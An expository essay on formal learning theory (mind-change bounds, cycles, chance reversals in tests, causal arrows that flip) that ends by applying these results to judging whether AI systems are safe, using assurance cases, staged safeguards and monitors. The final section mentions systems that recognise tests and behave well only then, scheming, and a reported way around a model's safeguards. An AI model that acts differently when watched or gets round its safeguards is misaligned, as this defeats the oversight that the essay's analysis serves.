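A method that guesses "a alone" may have to change its mind twice, once when b appears and again when c does. But "a alone" is false in that case, so the method doesn't give up a true answer. All three standards forbid guessing "b and c". If b appears and c does not, a reliable method that made this guess must eventually switch to "b alone", but c may still appear later, in which case the method gave up a true answer.

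### Why avoiding cycles requires the simpler answer

A cycle, in Genin and Kelly's sense, is a series of answers in which each contradicts the one before and the last entails the first. Their theorem states that a reliable method that never goes through a cycle never gives an answer while a simpler one is consistent with the evidence. The proof is another argument with a demon:

1. Suppose a method answers B although the evidence is also consistent with a simpler hypothesis A.
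2. The demon continues with observations from a stream on which A is true. The method is reliable, so it eventually answers A.
3. Because A is simpler than B, the observations so far are still consistent with B. The demon now switches to a stream that begins with the same observations and makes B true.
4. The method must eventually return to B. It has gone from B to A and back, and on this stream B was true all along.

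A method may name several possibilities at once, so the definition requires only that the last answer entail the first. A method that answers "one or two particles", then "none", then "two" has also gone through a cycle.

Kelly's original theorem, which supports preferring simple theories because they minimize retractions, requires comparing worst cases at each level of complexity. Here a single forced cycle is enough. Preferring simplicity again helps only when the truth is complex, since the method in the proof loses its true answer only when B, the more complex hypothesis, is true.

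A method that prefers simple answers can still cycle. In the example with three effects, it could alternate between "a alone" and "b alone" while it waits for the first effect, because neither answer is simpler than the other. Genin shows that some method never loses the truth if the answers can be listed so that, whenever one of them is true, the evidence eventually refutes every answer before it. The method always gives the first answer that the evidence has not refuted. It reaches the true answer once all the earlier ones are refuted, and then keeps it, because evidence does not refute a true answer. Genin calls a method progressive if it never drops a true answer after giving it, even to return to "?".

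### Questions that force the loss

For some questions, no reliable method can avoid losing a truth it already holds. When an engineer asks whether her pump will fail exactly twice, a demon can force any reliable method to answer "no", then "yes" after two failures, and "no" again after a third. Because the pump fails a third time, the first "no" was true and the change to "yes" was regressive.

The engineer can avoid such losses by asking how many times the pump will fail, provided she knows that the number is finite. The answers 0, 1, 2, … meet Genin's condition, because if the total is 5, five failures refute every smaller number. She always answers with the number of failures so far. If the pump fails five times, she changes her mind five times. The first four changes are from one false answer to another, and the fifth is from a false answer to the true one.

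Kelly and Genin, in *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, report a general result of this kind by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets. Any question that a method can answer in the limit has a more detailed version that a method can answer without cycles. But someone who cares only about the original question can still lose a truth. If the engineer uses her current total to answer whether the pump will fail exactly twice, she still goes from "no" to "yes" to "no", and so loses a true answer to that question, though not to the more detailed one.

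### Learning, unlearning and relearning

Children learning English often say "went", later switch to "goed", and eventually go back to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, because performance falls and then recovers. In 2005, Lorenzo Carlucci, John Case, Sanjay Jain and Frank Stephan asked whether a computer program that learns languages from positive data ever needs to learn this way.

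A learner without computational limits need never give up a correct conjecture. Each language in a learnable class has a finite set of members that no smaller language in the class includes. Whenever the learner needs a new conjecture, it can take the first language on a fixed list that fits the data and whose finite set has already appeared in them. It then keeps that conjecture until the data contradict it, which never happens if the conjecture is the true language.

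A program may be unable to find these finite sets, or to tell whether the data fit a conjecture. Whether it has to unlearn then depends on what counts as success:

| Criterion | What the learner must eventually do | Must some learners abandon a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Settle on one correct program | No |
| Vacillatory | Output only correct programs, from a limited number of different ones | Yes |
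| Behaviorally correct | Output only correct programs, possibly a new one each time | Yes |

Here, abandoning a correct answer means replacing a program for the right language with a program for a wrong one. Earlier work had settled the first and last rows, and Carlucci and his colleagues added the middle one. They proved that vacillatory learners forbidden to abandon correct answers can learn only classes that explanatory learners can also learn. Vacillating between several programs therefore adds power only when learners may abandon correct answers.

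They also found that a behaviorally correct learner can always do the same task without unlearning if the vacillatory learner needs at most two programs in the end, but not always if it needs three.

Cycles also include returns to false answers, and banning these restricts learning further. Ganesh Baliga and colleagues showed in 2000 that explanatory learners can no longer learn some classes of languages if they may never return to a language they have abandoned. For learners with limited computing power, avoiding all cycles is thus a stronger demand than never losing the truth. These theorems concern specially constructed classes of languages, so none of them shows that children need to say "goed".

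### Stable convergence

Hanti Lin proposed a standard for successful learning called stable convergence, which requires a method to converge to the truth and never give up the true answer once it has it. In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin uses this standard to defend the everyday inference from seeing many black ravens to the conclusion that all ravens are black, including those nobody will ever see.

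If a white raven stays hidden forever, the data are the same as if all ravens were black, so no method can be right in both situations. Lin therefore relaxes the goal by allowing a method to fail, for each hypothesis, on a topologically negligible set of possibilities. A white raven that stays hidden forever is a negligible exception among the ways some raven could be nonblack. But if all ravens are black, only one data stream is possible, so a method must succeed on it.

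The skeptical method fails this test, but a contrary method that eventually changes its answer still passes. Stability excludes the contrary method because a white raven may appear after the change, in which case the method abandoned a true answer.

Lin's standard does not count losses, so it can't rank methods for a question on which every reliable method may lose the truth. For "exactly two failures", an inquirer has to use a weaker standard, such as a bound on the number of reversals.

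### When a verdict can change by luck

All these arguments assume that observations can refute a hypothesis outright, which random samples seldom do. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time could still land tails a million times in a row. Sober therefore doubted that Schulte and Kelly's case for simplicity carries over to theories that make only probabilistic predictions. An unlucky sample may also reverse any verdict, so no method can guarantee a limit on its mind changes in the earlier sense.

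Genin responds by considering how likely a method is to give the true answer across all possible samples of a given size. A statistical method is reliable (statisticians say "consistent") if this probability approaches 1 as the sample grows, whatever the truth is. A chance reversal occurs when the method is less likely to give the true answer with a larger sample than with a smaller one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a toy test for whether a coin is fair. The test answers "not fair" if all flips come out the same, and "fair" otherwise. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, so that "not fair" is true. The probability of this answer is

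- 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 with two flips;
- 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37 with three flips.

The third flip causes a chance reversal of 0.21. This is unsurprising because the toy test is unreliable and its probability of giving the true answer keeps falling toward 0.

Sensible tests can have reversals too. Suppose a statistician knows that a coin is either fair or favors heads. She answers "favors heads" if the number of heads reaches a threshold, and otherwise suspends judgment. For each number of flips, she chooses the lowest threshold at which a fair coin has at most a 5 per cent chance of misleading her. If the coin really lands heads with probability 0.8, her test performs as follows:

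| Flips | Heads required | Chance of a false "favors heads" if the coin is fair | Chance of a true "favors heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| 9 | 8 | 2.0% | 43.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 37.6% |
| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 61.7% |

With eight flips, her chance of reaching the true answer is 0.8⁸ + 8 · 0.8⁷ · 0.2, or about 0.503. With ten it is 0.8¹⁰ + 10 · 0.8⁹ · 0.2, or about 0.376. The chance falls because the threshold has to be a whole number. With ten flips and a threshold of eight heads, she would wrongly call a fair coin biased 5.5 per cent of the time, just over her limit, so she has to require nine. A colleague who repeated her study with ten flips would therefore be less likely to reach the true answer than she was with eight.

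According to Genin, Michael Chernick and Christine Liu noticed this saw-toothed pattern in textbook tests in 2002, and others have raised similar worries about vaccine studies, consumer safety and agronomy. One of Genin's own tests, which checks whether an event has a probability above one half, has the same defect. When the true probability is 0.875, the test's chance of reaching the correct verdict falls by more than 0.06 as the sample size grows from 43 to 46.

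### Keeping reversals small

Better thresholds can make chance reversals smaller but cannot remove them. Any reliable method for deciding whether a coin is fair or biased has some probability a of answering "biased" after 100 flips of a fair coin. Since the method is reliable, this probability must fall close to 0 for some larger sample. If a coin's bias is slight enough, the method behaves almost as it would with a fair coin at both sample sizes. "Biased" is the true answer for this coin, but the probability of giving it falls from about a to almost 0.

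Genin therefore sets a weaker requirement. A reliable method is α-progressive if its probability of giving the true answer never falls by more than α between a smaller sample and any larger one. The encyclopedia's version compares only samples that differ by one observation, so many small falls could add up to a large one.

The argument about the slightly biased coin also shows that an α-progressive method must favor simple answers. Its probability of calling a fair coin biased can be at most α, because otherwise some coin would produce a reversal greater than α. Genin proves more generally that, whatever the truth is, such a method has a probability of at most α of giving any particular answer more complex than the truth. Kelly and Genin also have a version for cycles, in which a method's probabilities move from one answer to another and back.

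For many questions, Genin proves that such methods exist for every α above 0, however small. In one version, the possible answers form a finite list in which no later answer is simpler than an earlier one. The method works as follows:

1. It divides the sample into separate parts, one for each test, so that the results of the tests are independent.
2. The first test checks whether the first answer is true, the second whether the truth is among the first two answers, the third whether it is among the first three, and so on.
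3. The method gives the first answer whose test does not reject.

The method gives the third answer, for instance, when the first two tests reject and the third does not. The probability of this is the product of three probabilities. Genin designs the tests so that, as the sample grows, the first probability can fall by at most α/2, the second by at most α/4 and the third by at most α/8. The product can then fall by no more than the sum of these amounts, which is less than α however many tests there are.

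This gives statisticians a new way to interpret the error rates of tests they perform in sequence. Such a rate usually has no clear meaning for the search as a whole, but here it limits how much worse the search can become as more data arrive. The guarantee does not limit how long the method takes to find the truth, so even a method that ignores its data until it has a million observations can satisfy it.

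Genin also answers Fitzpatrick, who objected that efficient methods give us no reason to trust the predictions of our current theories. One reply is that a prediction can have no justification beyond the method that produced the theory behind it. The other is that "Which theory is true?" and "What will happen next?" are different questions and may need different methods. Neither reply gives an airline passenger a reason to expect the plane to stay up, and Genin accepts that any such reason needs further assumptions about the world. The new guarantee doesn't provide one either, because however many flips a statistician has, some biased coin is so nearly fair that an α-progressive method has a probability of at most about α of calling it biased.

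### Causal arrows that flip

Researchers who infer the direction of causation from observations alone cannot avoid large chance reversals. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, by Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, proves this for two standard kinds of causal graph. In one, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise that follows a bell curve. In the other, every variable has finitely many possible values.

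If two variables are correlated, either may cause the other, and a third variable often settles the direction. Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise more sleep better. Street noise affects sleep and seems unrelated to exercise. But among people who sleep equally well, those on noisier streets exercise more, presumably because something has to make up for the noise. This pattern suggests that exercise and noise both affect sleep, rather than sleep affecting exercise.

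A larger sample may then reveal a faint correlation between noise and exercise. All three variables are then related, and the direction of the arrow between exercise and sleep is undetermined again. A still larger sample may show that distance from a gym has a slight effect on exercise and no apparent relation to sleep, except among people who exercise equally often. By the same reasoning, sleep and distance both affect exercise, so the arrow flips to point from sleep to exercise. It could flip again if distance later turns out to be faintly related to sleep.

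The proof builds a series of graphs, starting from any graph that contains an arrow between X and Y and has k variables without links. To produce a flip, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson first add links between all the variables that already have some. The data then no longer determine the direction of any arrow among these variables, so Kelly and Mayo-Wilson can reverse the arrow between X and Y. They then connect one of the unlinked variables to fix the new direction. Each unlinked variable allows one flip.

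If the added links are weak enough, samples of a given size from one graph in the series look almost the same as samples from the one before it. A demon can therefore make any reliable method go through the whole series by choosing a single true graph with suitable link strengths. The method almost certainly draws the arrow one way at one sample size, the other way at a larger size, and so on for k flips. The total loss in chance over these changes comes arbitrarily close to k or exceeds it. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson consider the limit k a formality, since in practice there are always more variables that nobody has measured yet.

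Only the added links have to be weak. The link between X and Y can be as strong as one likes, so a mistake about its direction can matter in practice. In a large randomized experiment, an effect that researchers miss is probably too small to be important. But if they infer the wrong direction for a strong arrow from observational data, a policy that changes X may have no effect on Y when they expected a large one.

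Kelly and Mayo-Wilson simulated four published search programs, GES, CPC, PC and FCI, on data from a fixed graph, with 100 trials at each sample size. All four lost the true direction as the sample grew and later recovered it, although GES flipped fully to the false direction only after the strengths of the links were changed slightly. GES and CPC came close to the minimum of two full retractions, while PC and FCI did worse. At a sample size of about 10,000, PC's tests missed a real dependence in about a third of the trials. In those trials PC drew the arrow from X to Y, although an arrow from Y to X also fitted the data and was equally simple. X to Y was the true direction, but PC had reached it by mistake and gave it up as the sample grew. CPC avoided this extra retraction by checking more tests before it chose a direction.

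Some researchers would respond to the theorem by making stronger assumptions, for example that no real link is too weak to detect. Bayesians can choose initial probabilities that make flips unlikely. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prefer to accept the flips and judge search programs by how few unnecessary ones they add. They do not think researchers should give up on causal discovery. In their view, a method that keeps flips to a minimum is justified because no method can avoid them.

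Genin later proved that, under the usual assumptions linking causes to correlations, an α-progressive method for finding the whole graph exists for every α above 0, provided that graphs implying the same dependencies count as one answer. This is consistent with the flipping theorem because, while the arrow flips, the method moves from one false graph to another and so loses no true answer. But some of those false graphs contain the true direction of the arrow. Someone who asks only about that arrow may therefore have the right answer at first, lose it and regain it later, like the engineer who asks whether her pump will fail exactly twice. With enough unused variables, the flipping theorem implies that the chance of giving the right answer can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so no reliable method for the single arrow is α-progressive for any α below 1.

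The flips depend on the kind of noise. If the noise does not follow a bell curve, the data contain further clues about direction. Genin and Mayo-Wilson proved in 2020 that in this case, when the relationships are linear and no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, a reliable method can keep its probability of drawing an arrow the wrong way below any chosen level at every sample size. The method may have to suspend judgment for a long time first, because the noise can be very close to a bell curve. Genin showed in 2021 that this guarantee fails if there may be unmeasured common causes, although a method can still converge to the right direction.

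## How often a judgment that a system is safe may have to be reversed

A safety reviewer who approves an AI system is in much the same position as the ornithologist who has seen only black ravens. She has a finite record of tests and incidents, but her verdict covers all of the system's future behavior. How often she may have to reverse it depends on what she means by "safe" and what she can assume about future failures.

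The five models below are worked examples that apply the theorems on mind changes to such a record. There appears to be no published mind-change bound for a claim that an AI system is safe. The model with repairs adapts the closest published result, Namachivayam's bound for collateral that dips below the required value and recovers.

In every model, the reviewer learns each day whether the system has failed and whether engineers have repaired an earlier failure.

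| Question | What the reviewer may assume | Bound on mind changes |
|---|---|---|
| Will the record stay free of failures? | Nothing | 1 |
| Will there be at most k failures, with a repair after each? | Nothing | 2k + 1 |
| How many faults will appear in total? | The first incident reveals a ceiling on the remaining faults | ω, or ω·2 if engineers may raise the ceiling once |
| How many failures will there be in total? | The number is finite | No ordinal is high enough |
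| Will the system be safe every day from some day on? | Nothing | No method decides the question |

### A record without failures

"No failure will ever be recorded" has the same structure as "all ravens are black". The reviewer says "safe" until the first failure and "not safe" from then on, so she reverses her verdict at most once.

Waiting before giving a verdict does not rule out a reversal. If an evaluator tests a system for a year before approving it, the first failure may still come the next day. Her approval could be final only if she knew a date by which an unsafe system would have failed.

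A cautious reviewer may prefer to start with "not safe" and approve the system after enough successful tests. She may then have to reverse her verdict twice, once when she approves the system and again if it fails. If it fails, she will have given up a true verdict for a false one. She can avoid this by starting with "?" and withholding approval until she has an answer. The system stays out of use until she approves it, whether she starts with "not safe" or "?", so she can act cautiously without declaring it unsafe.

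The hypothesis is about the system's record, and a dangerous system can have a clean record if nobody ever triggers the danger. To draw conclusions about the system itself, a reviewer must also assume that any dangerous flaw will eventually cause a failure that someone notices.

### Failures that engineers repair

Few developers would abandon a system after one failure. Suppose "safe" means that the system will fail at most k times and that engineers will repair each failure. With k = 3, the worst case is as follows.

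| Event | Verdict | Reversals so far | Withdrawals of "safe" so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure yet | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| First failure | Not safe | 1 | 1 |
| First repair | Safe | 2 | 1 |
| Second failure | Not safe | 3 | 2 |
| Second repair | Safe | 4 | 2 |
| Third failure | Not safe | 5 | 3 |
| Third repair | Safe | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth failure | Not safe, for good | 7 | 4 |

In general, the reviewer needs 2k + 1 reversals, of which k + 1 withdraw "safe" and k restore it. As with the collateral, a demon can force all of them. A regulator who accepts at most five reversals can therefore set k to at most 2.

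Most of these reversals come from doubt about the repairs. If the reviewer knows that engineers will repair every failure, only the number of failures is uncertain. "At most three failures" is refutable, so she can keep saying "safe" through the first three and withdraw her verdict only at the fourth. Her verdict concerns the system's whole future, so she can call it safe even on a day when it is broken, and operators can switch it off until it works again without contradicting her.

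Without that knowledge, she may also have to give up true verdicts. Say the system fails three times and is repaired each time. If it then works for good, "safe" was true all along, and she withdrew it three times. If it fails a fourth time, "not safe" was true all along, and she abandoned it after each of the three repairs. A demon can force any reliable method to give up true verdicts in this way.

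The developer has to fix the limit k at the start. If the developer responds to a fourth failure by allowing for a fifth, the question has changed, so the old bound no longer applies. A developer who always allows for one more failure is claiming only that the failures will eventually stop.

### Faults whose number nobody knows at the start

Engineers may have no basis for choosing k before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the first incident leads them to a badly designed component, and an audit establishes that at most six faults remain. The reviewer wants to know how many faults will appear in total. She always answers with the number seen so far, which implies that none are left.

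Her mind-change counter starts at ω, drops to 6 at the first incident and falls by one at each later incident, so she may change her mind up to seven times. Nobody could have known this limit when she approved the system, because the audit might have allowed for 6,000 more faults instead of six.

The bound is ω·2 if the engineers may raise the ceiling once. Suppose two of the six faults appear, and the next fault is in a component the audit left out. A second audit then allows for 15 more faults. The counter runs ω·2, ω+6, ω+5, ω+4, 15, 14, …, and the reviewer changes her mind at most 19 times.

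With a bound of this kind, a regulator can't write a maximum number of withdrawals into a license. The license could instead require the developer to state a ceiling after the first incident and to say in advance how many times that ceiling may be revised. The ceiling must be a guarantee, because an estimate that engineers may exceed whenever they like doesn't limit the number of withdrawals.

Suppose the reviewer knows only that the number of failures is finite. This would be true if the system started with finitely many faults and each repair removed one without creating another. As with the pump, no ordinal bounds how many times she may change her mind about the total, because any number of further failures may follow any finite record.

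Assuming there will be finitely many failures and engineers will repair each one, the system will be permanently safe from some day on. The reviewer can say so before the first test and never have to retract it, but she can't tell whether the last failure has already happened.

If failures may continue forever, no method can decide whether the system will eventually always be safe, just as Bob could not decide whether the account would eventually always have enough collateral. The reviewer can still say "safe" whenever the system works and "not safe" whenever it is broken. She will then settle on "safe" exactly when the claim is true, but if failures keep recurring, she will go back and forth forever. After 50 reversals, she still cannot know whether the failures will end.

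### Timing and cost

A bound of one reversal is the same whether the system first fails the day after approval or 20 years later. It also gives no probability that the system will ever fail.

Two reviewers with the same bound on reversals can do very different amounts of harm, because the bound counts every reversal equally. Withdrawing approval from a system with ten test users is much easier than withdrawing it from one that hospitals depend on. Wrongly judging a system unsafe delays a useful product, while wrongly judging one safe may lead to injuries before anyone corrects the mistake.

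Critics of Kelly's particle game objected that it treats nature as an adversary. This objection is weaker when people attack AI systems, because attackers look for inputs that defeat the safeguards and choose when to use them. For accidental failures, a reviewer may reasonably care more about the average case than the worst case.

### Updates, random outputs and systems that recognize tests

Each bound applies to one question about one system, and developers often change their systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give an example of what this does to the evidence. Testers have validated a test oracle, their means of judging whether a test result is correct, on the previous version of a system. Since then, the requirements have changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby measure how strongly evidence e supports a claim c with a formula from the philosophers John Kemeny and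 Paul Oppenheim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Here P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The old results carry no information about the changed requirements, so they are equally likely whether or not the oracle is sound for the new version. The measure is therefore 0, and the old results are not evidence either way unless the testers learn more about what has changed.

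A thousand days without failure may be little evidence that a system is safe after an update. In that case, each version raises a new question with its own bound. If a developer releases 12 versions in a year and claims that each will never fail, the reviewer may have to withdraw 12 verdicts. The number of withdrawals has no limit if the developer can keep releasing new versions indefinitely.

A different problem is that a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that has produced 9,999 harmless answers may produce a harmful one next. For a widely used model, the claim that no failure will ever be recorded is probably false. The reviewer may prefer to claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, but no finite record can refute this claim. There is then no limit to how many times she may have to change her mind, because an unlucky sample can reverse any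 verdict.

Suppose the true rate is exactly one in 10,000 and the tests are independent. The probability that the system passes n tests without a failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is about 37 per cent for 10,000 tests and 5 per cent for 30,000. A reviewer who approves the system after 10,000 successful tests thus has more than a one-in-three chance of approving one that will fail about 100 times a day if people use it a million times a day.

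When the data are random, she can instead limit how far her chance of giving the true verdict may fall as the sample grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a fall to a failure to replicate a result. In its example, a test with 1,000 patients has a 90 per cent chance of correctly finding that a vaccine works, but a test with 1,500 patients has only an 80 per cent chance.

Tests are even less informative if the system can recognize them. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI treats this "eval-awareness" as an issue for its fixed sets of tests, along with whether their results carry over to real use. If a system behaves well whenever it is tested, its test record is the same whether or not it is safe in use, so no method that relies on such tests alone, however many, can converge to the right answer in both cases.

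The reviewer also needs records of the system in use. OpenAI monitors its models during training and deployment, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behavior. These methods can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss, but a failure that nobody detects gives the reviewer no reason to reverse a judgment that the system is safe.

### Defeaters and indefeasible justification

Safety engineers handle verdicts that later evidence may overturn by writing an assurance case, a tree of claims and arguments that connects evidence to a top claim such as "the system is safe". Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, requires developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, for example because the tests were run on an earlier version of the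 system. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens when someone raises a doubt. It may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates it, the claim it points to counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on that claim, including the top claim. The investigation can have three results:

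- If the developers refute the defeater, the original case stands, and they can keep the doubt on file for later assessors.
- If they confirm it, they must change the case and possibly the system. One possible change is to add a monitor that detects the dangerous condition while the system is running and masks it.
- They may also accept the flaw as a residual risk if they judge it insignificant enough.

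A second defeater can attack the first, a third can attack the second, and so on. These layers resemble the nested differences of verifiable hypotheses, since the claim may lose and regain its support as layers are added. But an unresolved defeater leaves the claim "unsupported", which is closer to "?" than to "not safe". Bloomfield and colleagues accept chains in which each defeater raises a different concern, but not chains in which each merely negates the one before, so the number of layers has no fixed limit.

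In Assurance 2.0, defeaters should be active only while people are developing or assessing the case. The reviewer has not yet given a verdict, so resolving a defeater at this stage does not count as a mind change. A thorough search for defeaters can therefore prevent some reversals after approval, but not all of them. Even if she has answered every known doubt about the claim "no failure will ever be recorded", the system may fail the next day.

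Bloomfield and Rushby call a justification "indefeasible" only if developers have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but the developers must know about them and have made a conscious decision about each.

This standard is weaker than the one in defeasibility theories of knowledge, which require that no further truth would overturn the belief. If a system never fails, the reviewer's belief that it never will may meet that stronger standard, but she can't tell whether it does. Bloomfield and Rushby need a standard that assessors can apply on the day of approval. A case can meet their standard and still turn out to be wrong, so a regulator should not read "indefeasible" as a promise that the verdict is final.

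Assurance 2.0 makes the assumptions behind a bound easier to find. Bloomfield and Rushby want each claim to follow deductively from the claims below it. If developers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, they also need evidence that the list is complete. This evidence has the same role as the ceiling on remaining faults. If it is sound, nobody will ever discover a hazard that is not on the list, but otherwise the number of such discoveries may have no limit.

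Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add a way to estimate how likely a case is to be right, which a mind-change bound cannot do. Among other tools, they use Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combined claim when nobody knows how its parts depend on each other. For two claims A and B, the bound is

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

If a safety claim depends on ten subclaims and an assessor is 99 per cent confident in each, her confidence that all ten are true may be as low as 90 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this calculation only as a supplement to their main criteria, which are the search for defeaters and the logic of the argument.

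### Safety cases for systems that keep changing

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI systems. It treats the top claim as unsupported until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It also proposes an order for investigating defeaters, because a faster decision may shorten the time people are exposed to a danger. This addresses the harm from a late reversal, which the number of mind changes does not measure.

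Some developers want dynamic safety cases, which they would update as new evidence arrives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains why this is hard at scale. Teams would have to collect and verify evidence continuously and keep track of which version it concerns. A running system may produce more data than they can handle. Revising the argument automatically takes a lot of computation, and there are no common standards for doing so.

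A dynamic safety case is close to what learning theorists call a method, because it gives a verdict at every stage of the record. But a method is a rule fixed in advance. If a developer decides only after each incident whether that incident counts against the system, there is no fixed rule from which to work out how often the verdict might change.

The question also has to be fixed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers do not share). DeepMind described the models it had evaluated and the test environments, but not the system it intended to deploy, so the reviewers found it unclear what the safety case was about.

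They recommend stating validity boundaries, which are the model versions, uses and levels of capability beyond which a safety case no longer holds. Without these, they warn, even a good case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change. People may then go on relying on a verdict of "safe" although nobody has judged the current system. An update that crosses a stated boundary ends the old question and requires a new verdict.

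*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording doubts about a safety case. The form has a field for the assumptions behind each assessment, such as that the test data are representative, so that reviewers can reassess the doubt when conditions change. A developer could use the same field to record a claimed upper limit on the number of remaining faults, since a mind-change bound depends on that claim being true.

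OpenAI has adopted part of this practice. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it said that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, assessment continues after approval, and the company also considers monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

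In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

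Reviewing a system in stages can increase the number of reversals while reducing the harm from the failures that cause them. Suppose each review concludes that no serious failure will occur at the next stage. Reviewers may have to withdraw three verdicts over the three stages, but only one if they review the system once, before public release. However, a failure in research or internal use affects fewer people than one after release, and a halt within 35 seconds limits the damage further. A company that cared only about minimizing reversals would have a reason to skip the early reviews, even though they make its models safer.

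### Two verdicts from 2026

On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, so the order in effect took them off the market.

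Evidence prompted this step. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the government's concerns to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. American customers lost access as a matter of policy, because the order was an export control based on nationality, and not because of a separate finding about the risk those customers posed.

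The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again. It restored Mythos 5 only for a group of government-approved US organizations. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had first reviewed the national security concerns. Neither Xinhua nor ABC News mentions a new test result. The decision was therefore a policy step, and their accounts don't show how much new evidence contributed to it.

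If we treat availability as a verdict, the verdict on Fable 5 reversed twice, from "safe" to "not safe" and back. In the model with repairs, this is one failure and one repair. For Mythos 5, the second change was to a new verdict, "safe enough for approved organizations".

But the government could restrict a model without judging it unsafe. The claim that nobody would ever get around Fable 5's safeguards was false after Amazon's report and still false in July. Anyone who approved the model again must have relied on a weaker claim, such as that the remaining risk was acceptable.

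ABC News also describes an executive order under which the government may examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if their developers agree. Reviewers may find some failures during this waiting period, before the public is exposed to them, but even if they approve a model after the full 30 days, they may still have to reverse that judgment later.

In the other sequence, which concerned OpenAI's model Astra, the judgments changed because of new evidence. Under OpenAI's policy, a model has "Critical" cybersecurity capability if, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet this threshold. On September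 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. The policy therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra.

This was not a mind change in the learning-theoretic sense, because "might" leaves the question open, as "?" does. OpenAI waited for more evidence before it gave an answer, so it had no answer to withdraw. The answer it gave, "this model can do it", is also the more stable of the two because it is verifiable, and one sound demonstration settles it for that version of the model. A reviewer who answers "this model cannot do it" must always allow for one reversal, since that claim is refutable at best and a better test may reveal an ability that every earlier test missed.
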